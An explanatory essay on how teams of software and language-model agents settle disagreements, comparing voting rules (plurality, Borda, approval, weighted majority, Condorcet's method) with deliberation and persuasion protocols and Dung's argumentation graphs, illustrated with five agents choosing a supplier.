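# How agent teams settle disagreements: voting compared with deliberation and persuasion

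## What a team has to settle when its members disagree

Members of a team of agents often disagree about a choice the team has to make, such as which supplier to use or which diagnosis to accept. An agent is a team member that forms its own opinion. In this research, agents are mostly software, and lately mostly large language models with a set of instructions, some tools and a memory. The two basic ways to settle the choice are to count the members' opinions and to have members give one another reasons until enough of them change their minds. In *Argumentation-based Information Exchange in Prediction Markets*, Ontañón and Plaza adopt the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's list of ways to reach a group judgement, which includes these two and a third, a market where the members bet on the answer.

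The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the theory of voting back to an eighteenth-century argument between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet over who should win when several candidates stand. In a vote, each agent reports its opinion in a ballot, which may name a single option, rank all the options, or give each one a score. A voting method is a function that takes the full list of ballots and returns a decision, using no other information about the agents.

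An argument gives evidence or reasons for a claim, as in "choose B, because A delivered late four times," whereas a ballot gives only a preference, such as "B, then C, then A." An agent that receives an argument can check it. In Ontañón and Plaza's scheme, the agent can also reply with a counterargument or a counterexample, which is a past case that fits the stated reason but turned out differently.

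The question has some practical importance because companies have begun to hand purchasing decisions to software. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart uses language-model agents from the firm Pactum to handle its smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with a supermarket chain in which agents draft purchase orders, justify the choice of supplier in each one, and wait for a human manager to approve it. In Flowr, several models may answer the same request, and another model then compares their answers and writes the decision, without a vote or a discussion among the models that disagreed.

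### Three sources of disagreement

Agents can disagree because they hold different evidence, judge the same evidence differently, or want different things. Suppose two agents are choosing a supplier. They may disagree because only one has seen last year's delivery records. If both have read the records, which list three late shipments out of forty, one may put the delays down to bad luck while the other sees a pattern. Even if they agree on every fact, they may disagree because one buys for the finance department and cares about price, while the other buys for the factory and cares about delivery dates. A software agent wants something only in the sense that its designers or instructions have given it a goal, but the conflict is just as real for the people the agents act for.

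*Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) contrasts two accounts of why groups disagree. On the "relativist" account, people differ in preferences or values, and the purpose of a group decision is to strike a fair compromise. On the "rationalist" account, people misjudge the merits of the options, and the purpose is to find the answer most likely to be correct. *Optimal Voting Rules* (Young, 1995) attributes the first view to modern social choice theory since the economist Kenneth Arrow and the second to Condorcet. The rationalist account suits any group whose members share a goal. Young's examples are central bankers who all want growth but differ over interest rates, and company directors who all want long-run profit but back different candidates for chief executive. Disagreements that come from different evidence or judgement fit the rationalist account, because one option is best for everybody,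 while those that come from different wants fit the relativist account.

The source of a disagreement matters because it affects which method a team needs. When agents hold different evidence, the obvious remedy is to pool it. A vote only counts the conclusions that each agent drew from its own share, so no agent sees all the evidence.

When agents judge the same evidence differently, they have no new facts to share, and the case for voting is much stronger. Condorcet showed that if voters choose between two options independently, and each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, the option with more votes is more likely to be correct. Discussion might still expose a mistake in someone's reasoning, but it also ends the independence that Condorcet's result depends on.

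When agents want different things, no fact can settle their disagreement, and a method that pulls them towards one view may do harm. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems...*, gave language-model agents three roles in an outpatient clinic: intake, provider and scheduler. Each agent rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime on a scale from 1 to 9. The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds, exchanging only scores in one condition and adding justifications and objections in another. For comparison, a third procedure averaged the scores. Averaging kept the differences between the roles, while discussion could erase or even reverse them, so a clinic that sets up such a team to represent three interests may end up with only one represented. The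 experiments used only Qwen3.5 models, and the effect may be weaker or stronger in others.

A team can't tell from a ballot which of these cases it is in. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, a voter may use a ballot to express a personal preference or a judgement about which candidate is stronger. The ranking "A, B, C" looks the same either way, and also when the voter has ranked the options insincerely to steer the result.

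### Five agents and three suppliers

Suppose five purchasing agents at one company must choose supplier A, B or C for a large order. All five want what is best for the company. They rank the suppliers as follows.

| Agents | Ranking | What the ranking rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A, B, C | Good recent experience with small orders from A |
| 4 and 5 | B, C, A | Older records of late deliveries by A |

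These rankings could arise in two situations. In the first, A has since fixed the fault that caused the late deliveries, and A is the best choice. In the second, the delays affect only large orders, which agents 1, 2 and 3 have no experience with, and B is the best choice.

The five ballots are identical in both versions. A voting method returns the same decision whenever it receives the same ballots, so it must pick the same supplier in both versions and is wrong in at least one. This holds whether the rule counts first choices, awards points down the ranking, or gives some agents more weight than others. To pick correctly in both versions, a weighted rule would need different weights in each, and somebody would already have to know which version was true to set them.

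Agents 1, 2 and 3 are right that A has served them well, and agents 4 and 5 are right that A used to deliver late. Nobody has reasoned badly, but each group has only half of the evidence. Discussion will help them tell the two versions apart only if some agent has, or can look up, the fact that separates them, such as a notice of the repair or the size of the late orders.

### Reading the reasons behind a split

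A three-to-two vote shows that a team is split, but not why. Wawer and Chudziak (2026) argue in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* that a vote alone does not show whether the agents misread the case or weigh the same considerations differently. Their system therefore compares the agents' written reasons as well as their conclusions. If the agents disagree and give different reasons, they probably do not yet understand the case in the same way, and the system looks for more context or starts another round of discussion. If they disagree but give similar reasons, the difference more plausibly lies in their values, and the system passes the case to a human. In the supplier example, agents 1, 2 and 3 would write about recent small orders and agents 4 and 5 about old late deliveries, so the rule would call for more context, which is the right response in both versions.

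Wawer and Chudziak tested the scheme on 600 items from a hate speech collection, using five agents that ran on the same model but were told to take different viewpoints, including harm, free expression and the law. Human annotators had already labelled the items, often disagreeing with one another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the annotators' average disagreement was 0.75 where the agents split for different reasons and 0.78 where they split for similar reasons. It was lower where the agents agreed, at 0.35 when their reasons differed and 0.64 when their reasons were similar. So the agents tend to split where people do. However, the figures only weakly support the distinction between the two kinds of split, and the choice of response depends on that distinction.

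*DiscoUQ* (2026) describes a finer measure. Five agents answer a question separately, and if they disagree, a language model scores their reasoning on several points, including how far the majority and the minority cite the same facts and how much new information the minority brings. The five purchasing agents would presumably score low on shared facts and high on new information from the minority, which is a fair sign that the evidence is spread across the team.

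Factual disagreements are easier to classify after the fact than disagreements about strategy or meaning. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), two graders labelled the disagreements that arose while AI agents worked on a joint task. They agreed well on whether a disagreement was factual, for instance about what a cell contained or whether a move was legal, with a kappa of 0.70 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.48 for disagreements about strategy, or about whether the agents meant the same thing. A system that chooses how to settle a disagreement by its source will sometimes get the source wrong, and more often when the disagreement is not about facts.

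### Time, deliberation and persuasion

*Tasks for Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues, 2013) describes a case similar to the supplier example. The paper reviews work on groups of software agents that bargain as a single party, such as agents representing friends who want to book a holiday together. People form such teams partly because the members know different things and partly because they represent different interests, so disagreement is to be expected. One early task is to decide with whom to negotiate. If one member has had bad experiences with a vendor while the others have had good and more recent ones, the team may discard the lone member's opinion. According to the review, classic voting schemes need few interactions but may not be expressive enough to find the best option here, whereas deliberation and persuasion can reveal and resolve such differences.

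Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues then recommend a method according to the time available. If time is short and the team has many possible opponents to compare, voting may suit it better, since it may require fewer messages. If time matters less, they recommend deliberation, because argument can uncover a case like that of the vendor. This is a reasoned suggestion, not an experimental finding, and they add that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet applied either method to choosing negotiation opponents. The recommendation also depends on time alone, although a team with plenty of time and a plain conflict of interest gains less from deliberating than a team whose members each hold different information.

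Deliberation and persuasion both consist of exchanging arguments, but they have different aims. In deliberation, a team exchanges proposals and arguments to decide what to do together. In persuasion, one agent tries to change another's opinion. Both terms come from a classification of human dialogues by the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe. *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*, by McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons, gave the first formal framework for deliberation, including the rules for what each participant may say. In their survey *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, McBurney and Parsons (2009) note that deliberating agents may start with partial or conflicting information and with conflicting preferences, and that most actual conversations mix several types of dialogue.

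Whether a group uses persuasion or deliberation can change the outcome. In *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues*, three people at a conference, Jane, Harry and George, choose between an Italian restaurant, a Thai one and a fast-food place. Their underlying views are the same in both scenarios. In the persuasion scenario, Harry argues for the Thai restaurant from the start. George worries about the cab fare and Jane wants healthy food, but Harry answers both objections and they go to the Thai restaurant. In the deliberation scenario, nobody commits to an option at first. The three put forward facts and criteria, agree that wine and atmosphere matter more than price, and choose the Italian restaurant because it is closer. In persuasion, the best option is the best one for the agent being persuaded, who may judge it entirely by its own preferences, whereas in deliberation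 it is the best one for the group as a whole. These standards coincide when agents share a goal, as the five purchasing agents do, but differ when agents want different things.

Advocates of voting hold that a team decides best, and most efficiently, when each member forms its opinion alone and a fixed rule counts the votes. Advocates of deliberation and persuasion hold that members should exchange arguments until enough of them agree, because the best option may depend on something only one of them knows. Others would combine the methods by letting the agents argue for a limited time and then vote if they still disagree.

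The system in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) can end a discussion once half, two thirds or all of the agents agree, put their answers to a vote, or hand them to a judge. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared methods like these and found that consensus worked best on tasks that test knowledge and voting on tasks that test reasoning. This is roughly what one would expect, since a knowledge question depends on facts that one agent may recall and another may not, while a reasoning problem usually gives every agent all the facts.

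## The case for voting

The case for voting is strongest when agents share a goal and the same evidence but judge that evidence differently. If they are choosing between two options, judge independently, and are all equally reliable and better than a coin toss, no other way of combining their votes is more likely to pick the right option than a simple majority. The claim needs more care with three or more options, because the team first has to choose how to count the votes, and that choice can decide the winner.

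### Four ways to count the supplier ballots

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines more than a dozen voting rules, including the following four. Under plurality rule, each agent votes for one option, and the option with the most votes wins. Under majority rule, each agent also votes for one option, but an option needs votes from more than half of the agents to win, so there may be no winner. Under approval voting, each agent votes for every option it finds acceptable, and the option with the most votes wins. Under the Borda count, each agent ranks all the options. With m options, each ballot gives m−1 points to its first choice, m−2 to its second and so on down to zero, and the option with the most points wins.

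Three of the five purchasing agents rank the suppliers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Which supplier gets the order depends on the voting rule.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Majority (three votes needed) | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Approval, if every agent approves its top two | 3 | 5 | 2 | B |
| Approval, if agents 1, 2 and 3 approve only A | 3 | 2 | 2 | A |
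| Borda | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| Borda, without C on the list | 3 | 2 | – | A |

In the Borda count, A gets two points from each of agents 1, 2 and 3 and none from the other two, for a total of six. B gets one point from each of the first three agents and two from each of the other two, so it wins with seven.

Plurality and majority voting count only first places, so A wins although two of the five agents think it the worst choice. The Borda count favors an option that ranks fairly high on every ballot, such as B, which nobody ranks lower than second. Approval voting favors options that many agents find acceptable, but the result depends on each agent's cutoff for approval, which a ranking does not show.

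Plurality rule ignores voters' lower rankings, so when first choices are split it can elect a candidate that most voters rank last. In an example that Borda used, 21 voters give eight first places to one candidate, seven to a second and six to a third. The candidate with eight wins under plurality rule. But the other 13 voters all rank that candidate last, so it would lose 13 to 8 in a two-way vote against either rival.

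The Borda count has a different weakness, because removing a losing option can change the winner. Every agent ranks supplier C below B, yet A would win if C were removed. An option's Borda score is the number of times it ranks above another option, counted across all ballots. B's seven points come from two wins over A and five over C, while A's six come from three wins over B and three over C. So A beats B head to head but loses on points because B does better against C.

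Condorcet attacked Borda's method on this ground, as Young recounts. In Condorcet's example, 81 voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul 41 to 40 and beats Jack 60 to 21. But Paul has 39 first places and 31 second places, Peter has 31 first and 39 second, and each has 11 last places. Any scheme that gives more points for a first place than for a second therefore puts Paul ahead of Peter.

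Young gives an example with 100 voters in which the Borda count ranks three serious options b, a, c. Adding three weak options, each of which loses to all the serious ones, reverses the order to c, a, b. In a team whose agents can propose options as well as vote on them, an agent could use this to steer the result without changing any votes, and so could whoever writes the list of candidates.

### Arrow's theorem

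Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can avoid all of these faults, if they include breaking any of a few conditions that most people would want a rule to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking. The procedure must accept any combination of rankings. It must always return a ranking, perhaps with ties. If every agent prefers one option to another, the group ranking must put that option higher too. No single agent may get its way on every pair regardless of the others. The group's order of any two options must depend only on how the agents order those two. With more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions.

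The Borda count fails the last condition. If agents 4 and 5 moved C from second place to last, A would win 8 to 7, even though no agent had changed its preference between A and B. Deciding each pair of options by majority meets the condition but doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose one agent ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

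Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so it doesn't cover agents that report grades, but those agents still need to choose a voting rule. In one example from the entry on voting methods, five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4. A has the highest average grade, B has the highest median grade, and C would beat either of them head to head.

Choosing a voting rule is difficult only when there are three or more options. For two options, the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, respects unanimity and always breaks a tie in favour of an option that gains support. A team that can reduce its choice to two options therefore has a good reason to do so.

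### How a majority outperforms its members

The main argument that voting finds right answers is Condorcet's result about independent voters, the jury theorem, which also gives the size of the gain. If n agents, with n odd, choose between two options and each is right with probability p, the probability that a majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly k agents are right, and the sum covers every k that makes a majority. If p is above one half, P rises with each pair of agents added and approaches 1 as the team grows, but if p is below one half, P falls towards 0.

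If five agents are each right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 30.9%, exactly four 36.0%, and all five 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time.

| Each agent is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% | 15.4% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
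| 70% | 83.7% | 98.3% |

The size of the majority also indicates how likely it is to be right. If the two options are equally likely beforehand and each agent is right with probability p, each vote of the lead multiplies the odds in favour of the leading option by p/(1−p). When each agent is right 70% of the time, a five-to-nothing vote is right 98.6% of the time and a four-to-one vote 92.7%. A three-to-two vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single agent, because four of the votes cancel out. Since the odds depend on the lead in votes, a narrow percentage lead can be strong evidence in a large group. In Young's example, 100 voters who are each right 60% of the time split 55 to 45, and the larger side is about 58 times as likely to be right as the smaller.

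The same arithmetic shows that requiring unanimity can make a group less accurate. Young imagines twelve jurors who are each right 60% of the time, with a guilty and an innocent defendant equally likely. A simple majority reaches the correct verdict about 66.5% of the time, counting ties as failures. Requiring a unanimous vote to convict gives the correct verdict barely more than half the time, because the jurors almost never all agree and so acquit nearly everyone. Unanimity makes sense if a false conviction is much worse than a false acquittal, but a team that only wants the right answer does better with a majority vote.

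The theorem's assumption that each agent is right more than half of the time can be relaxed when there are more than two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Christian List and Robert Goodin showed that plurality rule also converges on the correct option as the group grows, provided that each agent is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one. Suppose that five agents choose among three suppliers, and each picks the best one 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. Plurality, with ties broken at random, picks the best supplier 44.7% of the time, a small gain over a single agent. With only two options, a majority vote among five agents who were each right 40% of the time would be right less often than a single agent.

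### When agents make the same mistakes

The case for voting depends most on the assumption that voters' errors are independent, which is also the hardest assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops agents from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, voters usually share evidence, concepts and working conditions, and whatever misleads one of them tends to mislead the rest. Software agents are an extreme case, because five agents that run on the same language model and read the same file share their training as well as their evidence.

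Voting helps less when the same evidence misleads every agent. Suppose the evidence is plain in 80% of cases, where each agent is right 85% of the time, and misleading in the other 20%, where each is right only 10% of the time. Each agent is still right 70% of the time overall, but five agents reach a correct majority 78.0% of the time, instead of the 83.7% expected if their errors were independent. The more serious problem is that adding agents soon stops helping. The majority cannot be right more than 80% of the time, because a larger team is even more likely to be wrong in the misleading cases.

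This example follows a version of the jury theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry. They assume that agents err independently given the facts they share, and that those facts help more often than they mislead. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling below 100%, equal to the probability that the shared facts point the right way plus half the probability that they point neither way. Shared facts also make Condorcet's original assumptions hard to satisfy together. The agents' errors look independent only given everything they have in common, and if that includes a misleading document, the agents are no longer more likely to be right than wrong.

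The limit on a vote's accuracy rises if agents can produce new evidence. The entry gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient, so that every extra doctor adds information instead of another reading of the old information. Even then, something about the patient may spoil all the tests at once. This suggests that five agents with different models and sources are more useful to a team than fifty copies of one agent.

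### Weighting votes by track record

Condorcet's version also assumes that all the agents are equally accurate. If one is much better than the others, an equal vote can be less accurate than that agent alone. For example, if one agent is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time, an equal vote among the five is right 78.6% of the time.

Ignoring the others is not generally the best policy either, and the best weights follow from a short argument. Suppose that options a and b are equally likely to be correct beforehand, that agent i is right with probability $p_i$ whichever one is correct, and that the agents err independently. If a is correct, the probability of the observed ballots is the product of $p_i$ for every agent who chose a and $1-p_i$ for every agent who chose b. If b is correct, the two factors change places. Dividing the first probability by the second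 gives

$$\prod_{i \text{ chose } a} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;\times \prod_{j \text{ chose } b} \frac{1-p_j}{p_j}$$

Option a is the better choice when this ratio is greater than 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so a wins when the total of log(p/(1−p)) over its supporters exceeds the total over b's supporters. The best rule is therefore still a vote, with each agent's vote weighted by log(p/(1−p)). Young credits the result to Nitzan and Paroush and to Shapley and Grofman, who published it in the early 1980s. An agent that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight because its vote is evidence for the other option.

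With natural logarithms, an agent who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, about 5.4 times the 0.41 of an agent who is right 60% of the time. The four weaker agents have a combined weight of 1.62, so the weighted vote always follows the expert and is right 90% of the time. It would take six weaker agents, all voting the same way, to outvote the expert.

Weaker agents start to matter when there are two experts, as in Young's example of a central bank where two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A weighted vote follows the two experts when they agree. When they disagree, which happens in 18% of cases, the majority of the other three decides. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an equal vote and 90% for a single expert.

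Teams usually estimate the weights from past decisions whose results they have since learned. If the estimates are wrong and the supposed expert is no better than the other four agents, the weighted vote still follows it every time and is right 60% of the time, while an equal vote would be right 68.3% of the time. An agent's record on one kind of decision may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Equal weights are a sensible default when records are short, although the theory guarantees that they are optimal only when the agents are equally good.

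### Ballots as noisy readings of a true ranking

With three or more options, the same reasoning gives a test for choosing among voting rules. Suppose the options have a true ranking from best to worst, and each ballot reflects it imperfectly. A team that knew how its agents tend to err could calculate how probable its ballots would be under each possible ranking, then choose the ranking that makes them most probable, called the maximum likelihood estimate.

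Condorcet assumed that an agent comparing any two options gets their order right with a fixed probability p, independently for each pair. Under this assumption, the most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the voters on the most pairwise comparisons. Young gives Condorcet's example of 60 voters comparing three policies to reduce crime: more police, longer sentences and training for ex-convicts. Police beats sentences 33 to 27, sentences beats training 42 to 18, and training beats police 35 to 25, so the majorities form a cycle. The ranking "sentences, training, police" agrees with the voters on 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 comparisons, more than any other. The method resolves the cycle by overriding its narrowest majority. Condorcet solved the problem for three options but made mistakes with more, and Young supplied the general solution.

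The method's ranking is also hard to distort by adding weak options. In Young's example with three serious options and three weak ones, it ranks the serious options in the same order whether or not the weak ones are included. An option that beats every other option head to head always ranks first.

On the supplier ballots, the ranking A, B, C matches 11 of the agents' comparisons, B, A, C matches 10, and B, C, A matches 9. So A, B, C is the most likely ranking. But A is not necessarily the supplier most likely to be best, because each supplier comes first in two of the six possible rankings. Suppose all six are equally likely beforehand. If the agents get each comparison right 70% of the time, A has a 62% chance of being best and B has a 37% chance. If they get it right only 55% of the time, B is more likely to be best, by 44% to 40%. The two are equally likely to be best when the agents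 are right about 59% of the time.

The Borda count explains the reversal. When agents are barely better than chance, the probability that an option is best depends almost entirely on the total support for the rankings that put it first. This total is 11 + 6 = 17 for A and 10 + 9 = 19 for B. With three options and five agents, it is always twice the option's Borda score plus five, so the Borda winner is the best guess. A team of weak judges that wants a single winner should therefore use the Borda count, while a team of fairly good judges should give more weight to head-to-head majorities.

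All of this depends on Condorcet's account of how agents err, and other accounts favour other rules. Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia's *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* builds on earlier work in which Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm examined whether any pattern of independent errors would make each familiar rule the best estimator. Such a pattern exists for the Borda count, plurality and every other rule that awards points by position, as well as for Condorcet's method. Among rules that treat the options alike, one exists exactly when each ballot gives a score to every possible ranking and the ranking with the highest total wins. The score can be the logarithm of the ballot's probability if that ranking were correct, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

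Their construction also gives the pattern of errors for which the Borda count is best. The table shows how often an agent would report each ranking if the true one were A, B, C. In both columns, a ranking with two neighbours swapped is half as likely as the correct ranking.

| Ballot | Errors that suit the Borda count | Errors that suit Condorcet's method |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 43% | 38% |
| A, C, B | 22% | 19% |
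| B, A, C | 22% | 19% |
| B, C, A | 5% | 10% |
| C, A, B | 5% | 10% |
| C, B, A | 3% | 5% |

The Borda count suits agents who often confuse neighbouring options but rarely rank the best one last. If the agents err this way, two ballots that rank A last are strong evidence against A, and the most likely ranking of the suppliers is B, A, C. Whether real agents err this way has to be tested. In the version of the supplier story where A has fixed its fault, agents 4 and 5 rank the best supplier last because of old records, so the Borda count would give their ballots too much weight.

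Some voting rules suit no pattern of independent errors. Conitzer and colleagues list four: Bucklin, Copeland (which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win), maximin and ranked pairs. All four can produce the same ranking from two groups of agents voting separately but a different ranking when the groups' votes are combined, even though two batches of evidence for the same conclusion ought to support it jointly. Such rules may still be fair ways to compromise between agents who want different things, but they are hard to defend as ways of finding the best option.

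### Independence, equal influence and a definite end

Advocates also have reasons for voting that apply whichever rule the team adopts. One is that voting protects whatever independence the agents have. In a simple model from the literature on jury theorems, one agent is a leader, and each of the others copies the leader's answer with some probability and otherwise judges for itself. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and all judge independently, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If the four followers copy half of the time, that falls to 73.0%, although each agent is as accurate as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that discussion usually improves the members' own judgement as well, so it may be worth some loss of independence.

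Unweighted voting also gives every agent the same influence. Two agents could swap ballots without changing the result, and an agent that writes at length or with great confidence still has one ballot. A weighted vote gives agents unequal influence, but the team sets the weights in advance and can inspect them.

A vote is also certain to end in a decision if the team uses a plurality or points rule and has a way to break ties. Each agent sends one ballot, somebody counts them, and if a deadline arrives early the team can count the ballots it has. Majority rule may find no winner. If three agents rank three options in a circle, as above, no rule that treats the agents alike and the options alike can pick one winner. A team can agree in advance that the cheapest tied option wins, or it can draw lots.

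Finally, anyone who has the ballots and the rule can repeat the count. Agents must disclose their ballots at least to whoever counts them, and Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues doubt that agents acting for different people will always share their full preferences with a mediator or report them honestly. Disclosure is less of a problem when the agents work for one company. A manager who reviews the supplier decision can recount the five ballots in a few seconds, see that A won by one vote, and check whether a different rule would have chosen B.

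## The case for deliberation and persuasion

A recount of the five ballots can confirm that supplier A won by one vote, but it can't settle whether A's late deliveries still matter. Advocates of deliberation think a team should settle such questions before it votes. They regard an agent's opening opinion as a first guess from whatever evidence the agent happens to hold, so an early vote adds up guesses that some agents would have revised after seeing one another's files. Ontañón and Plaza, in *An Argumentation-based Framework for Deliberation in Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish bargaining, which takes agents' preferences as given, from deliberation, in which agents form their preferences.

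When an agent states its reasons, its teammates can find mistakes in them. An agent relying on old evidence can drop it when a teammate presents newer evidence. The team may also arrive at an option that nobody had listed, which a vote over a fixed list cannot do.

Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons (2001), in *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, explain how a team can find such an option even if no member is especially inventive. Suppose the best plan is to split the large order between A and B. The plan works only because B accepts half-size orders, which only agent 4 knows, and the factory can use the goods in two batches, which only agent 2 knows. The two agents can soundly argue for the split only by combining what they know. Many designers of software agents allow an agent to propose only what it can already justify. Hitchcock and colleagues reject this restriction for deliberation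 because it would prevent any agent from suggesting the split.

Hitchcock and colleagues also limit deliberation to conversations in which participants may judge options by different criteria but are not trying to protect personal interests. If agents hold back information or preferences, the conversation is a negotiation under this definition. The case for deliberation is therefore strongest for teams that share a goal, like the five purchasing agents.

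### The stages of a deliberation

Hitchcock and colleagues divide a deliberation into eight stages, the same eight that McBurney and colleagues later named the eightfold way.

| Stage | What the agents do |
|---|---|
| Open | One agent raises a question about what to do, and at least one other joins |
| Inform | Agents discuss the goals, the limits on possible actions, the relevant facts and the criteria for judging proposals |
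| Propose | Agents suggest possible actions |
| Consider | Agents comment on the proposals, using the different criteria |
| Revise | Agents change the proposals, goals or criteria in the light of the comments, and check facts |
| Recommend | One agent puts an action to the group, and the others accept it or not |
| Confirm | Every agent confirms its acceptance |
| Close | The agents leave the dialogue |

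Only a few rules fix the order of the stages. Open comes first and happens once. Agents must go through Inform before any stage except Open and Close, and they must make a proposal before they can comment on, revise or recommend one. Confirm can only follow Recommend, and a successful Confirm leads to Close. Otherwise agents may return to any stage any number of times.

This freedom lets an objection change a proposal instead of just counting against it. In an example from Hitchcock and colleagues, three participants discuss possible health risks from mobile phones. One proposes banning sales and another proposes doing nothing. The group notes that a ban carries the lowest risk but a high economic cost, and the first participant responds with a new option, limiting use. Another participant then adds feasibility as a criterion and judges the limits impractical, so the first says they prefer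 a ban to limits. The example stops before anyone makes a recommendation.

The framework also restricts what agents may say. Each agent's assertions go on a public record, and the agent can retract them. An agent may state a preference between two options only after somebody has evaluated both, so that the others have a stated reason to challenge. Any agent may ask another to justify an assertion, and the other must then retract it or try to persuade the questioner. Persuasion therefore takes place within deliberation, on single points, while the group's main question stays open.

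Walton, Toniolo and Norman (2014), in *Missing Phases of Deliberation Dialogue for Real Applications*, object that agents can assert new facts only in the Inform stage, so the model works badly when circumstances change during the discussion. The 2001 rules partly address this, since agents can return to the Inform stage at any time. Walton and colleagues also tested whether it matters how freely a protocol lets agents volunteer facts. They gave pairs of software agents conflicting plans of about 50 actions each and had them argue over the conflicts. Under one protocol, an agent could volunteer facts about its situation at any point. Under the other, it could object to a proposed action and explain itself when asked, but not volunteer anything. Over 275 pairs of plans, they report more successful outcomes when agents could volunteer facts.

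### Attack graphs on three supplier arguments

A protocol fixes which messages agents may send, but not which arguments should prevail. The standard account of which arguments should prevail comes from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung ignores what the arguments contain and represents them as points in a graph, with arrows showing which arguments attack which others.

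Take three arguments from the version of the supplier case in which A has fixed its fault:

- **a**: choose A, because its recent deliveries arrived on time.
- **b**: choose B, because A has delivered late.
- **c**: A has since repaired the fault that caused the late deliveries.

Only one supplier can get the order, so a and b attack each other. Argument c attacks b, because it removes b's reason.

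Dung calls an argument acceptable with respect to a set S if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of S attacks the attacker. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. The arguments a cautious reasoner should accept form the grounded extension, which is found by starting with the empty set and applying F until the set stops changing.

1. F(∅) = {c}. Nothing attacks c, while a and b each have an attacker that the empty set cannot answer.
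2. F({c}) = {a, c}. The only attacker of a is b, and c attacks b.
3. F({a, c}) = {a, c}. The set no longer changes, so the team should choose A.

Without c, a and b attack each other, so the first step gives the empty set and a cautious reasoner accepts neither argument. Dung also defines a bolder standard, the preferred extension, which is a largest possible set of arguments that don't attack one another and can answer every attack from outside. Here there are two, {a} and {b}, so this standard permits either supplier but does not choose between them.

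In the other version of the case, the third argument is different:

- **d**: A's late deliveries were all large orders, and this order is large.

This attacks a, which rests on small orders. The same procedure gives {d} and then {b, d}, so the team should choose B.

| Arguments | Attacks | Grounded extension | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a and b attack each other | empty | undecided |
| a, b, c | also c → b | {a, c} | A |
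| a, b, d | also d → a | {b, d} | B |
| a, b, c, d | also c → b, c → d, d → a | {a, c} | A |

The last row combines the two cases. The late orders were all large, but A has since repaired the fault, so neither b nor d counts against it any longer and A is again the right choice. The agents could discover d first, lean towards B, and return to A when one of them finds the repair notice.

The number of agents who hold an argument does not matter. Three agents hold a and two hold b, but each argument appears in the graph once, and the outcome depends on which one has an unanswered attacker. A single agent with the decisive fact can therefore overturn a majority, but so can one with a false claim that no teammate is able to attack. Dung's method relies on the agents to judge correctly which arguments defeat which. If agent 5 misreads an old invoice as a repair notice and nobody checks, c enters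 the graph and A wins, even if A still delivers large orders late.

### The supplier case argued out

The discussion begins the same way in both versions. Agent 1 asks which supplier should get the large order, and the other four join. In the Inform stage, they agree on the goal of on-time delivery at a reasonable price. Agents 1, 2 and 3 report that their recent orders from A arrived on time, while agents 4 and 5 report older orders that arrived late. Agent 1 then proposes A, and agent 4 proposes B.

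In the Consider stage, agents 1 and 4 ask each other to justify their claims about A. Agent 1 cites its recent orders as evidence that A is reliable, and agent 4 cites the old records as evidence that A is unreliable. This is still the deadlock of a and b. But all five agents now know that A used to be late and recently was not, which none of them knew before. They can also see that learning what caused the delays, and whether the cause still exists, would settle the matter. In the Revise stage they look for the answer.

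Suppose A has fixed the fault. Agent 4 searches A's correspondence and finds a repair notice dated after the last late delivery. Agents 4 and 5 retract their claim that A is unreliable because their evidence is out of date. Agent 1 recommends A, and all five agents accept and confirm the recommendation.

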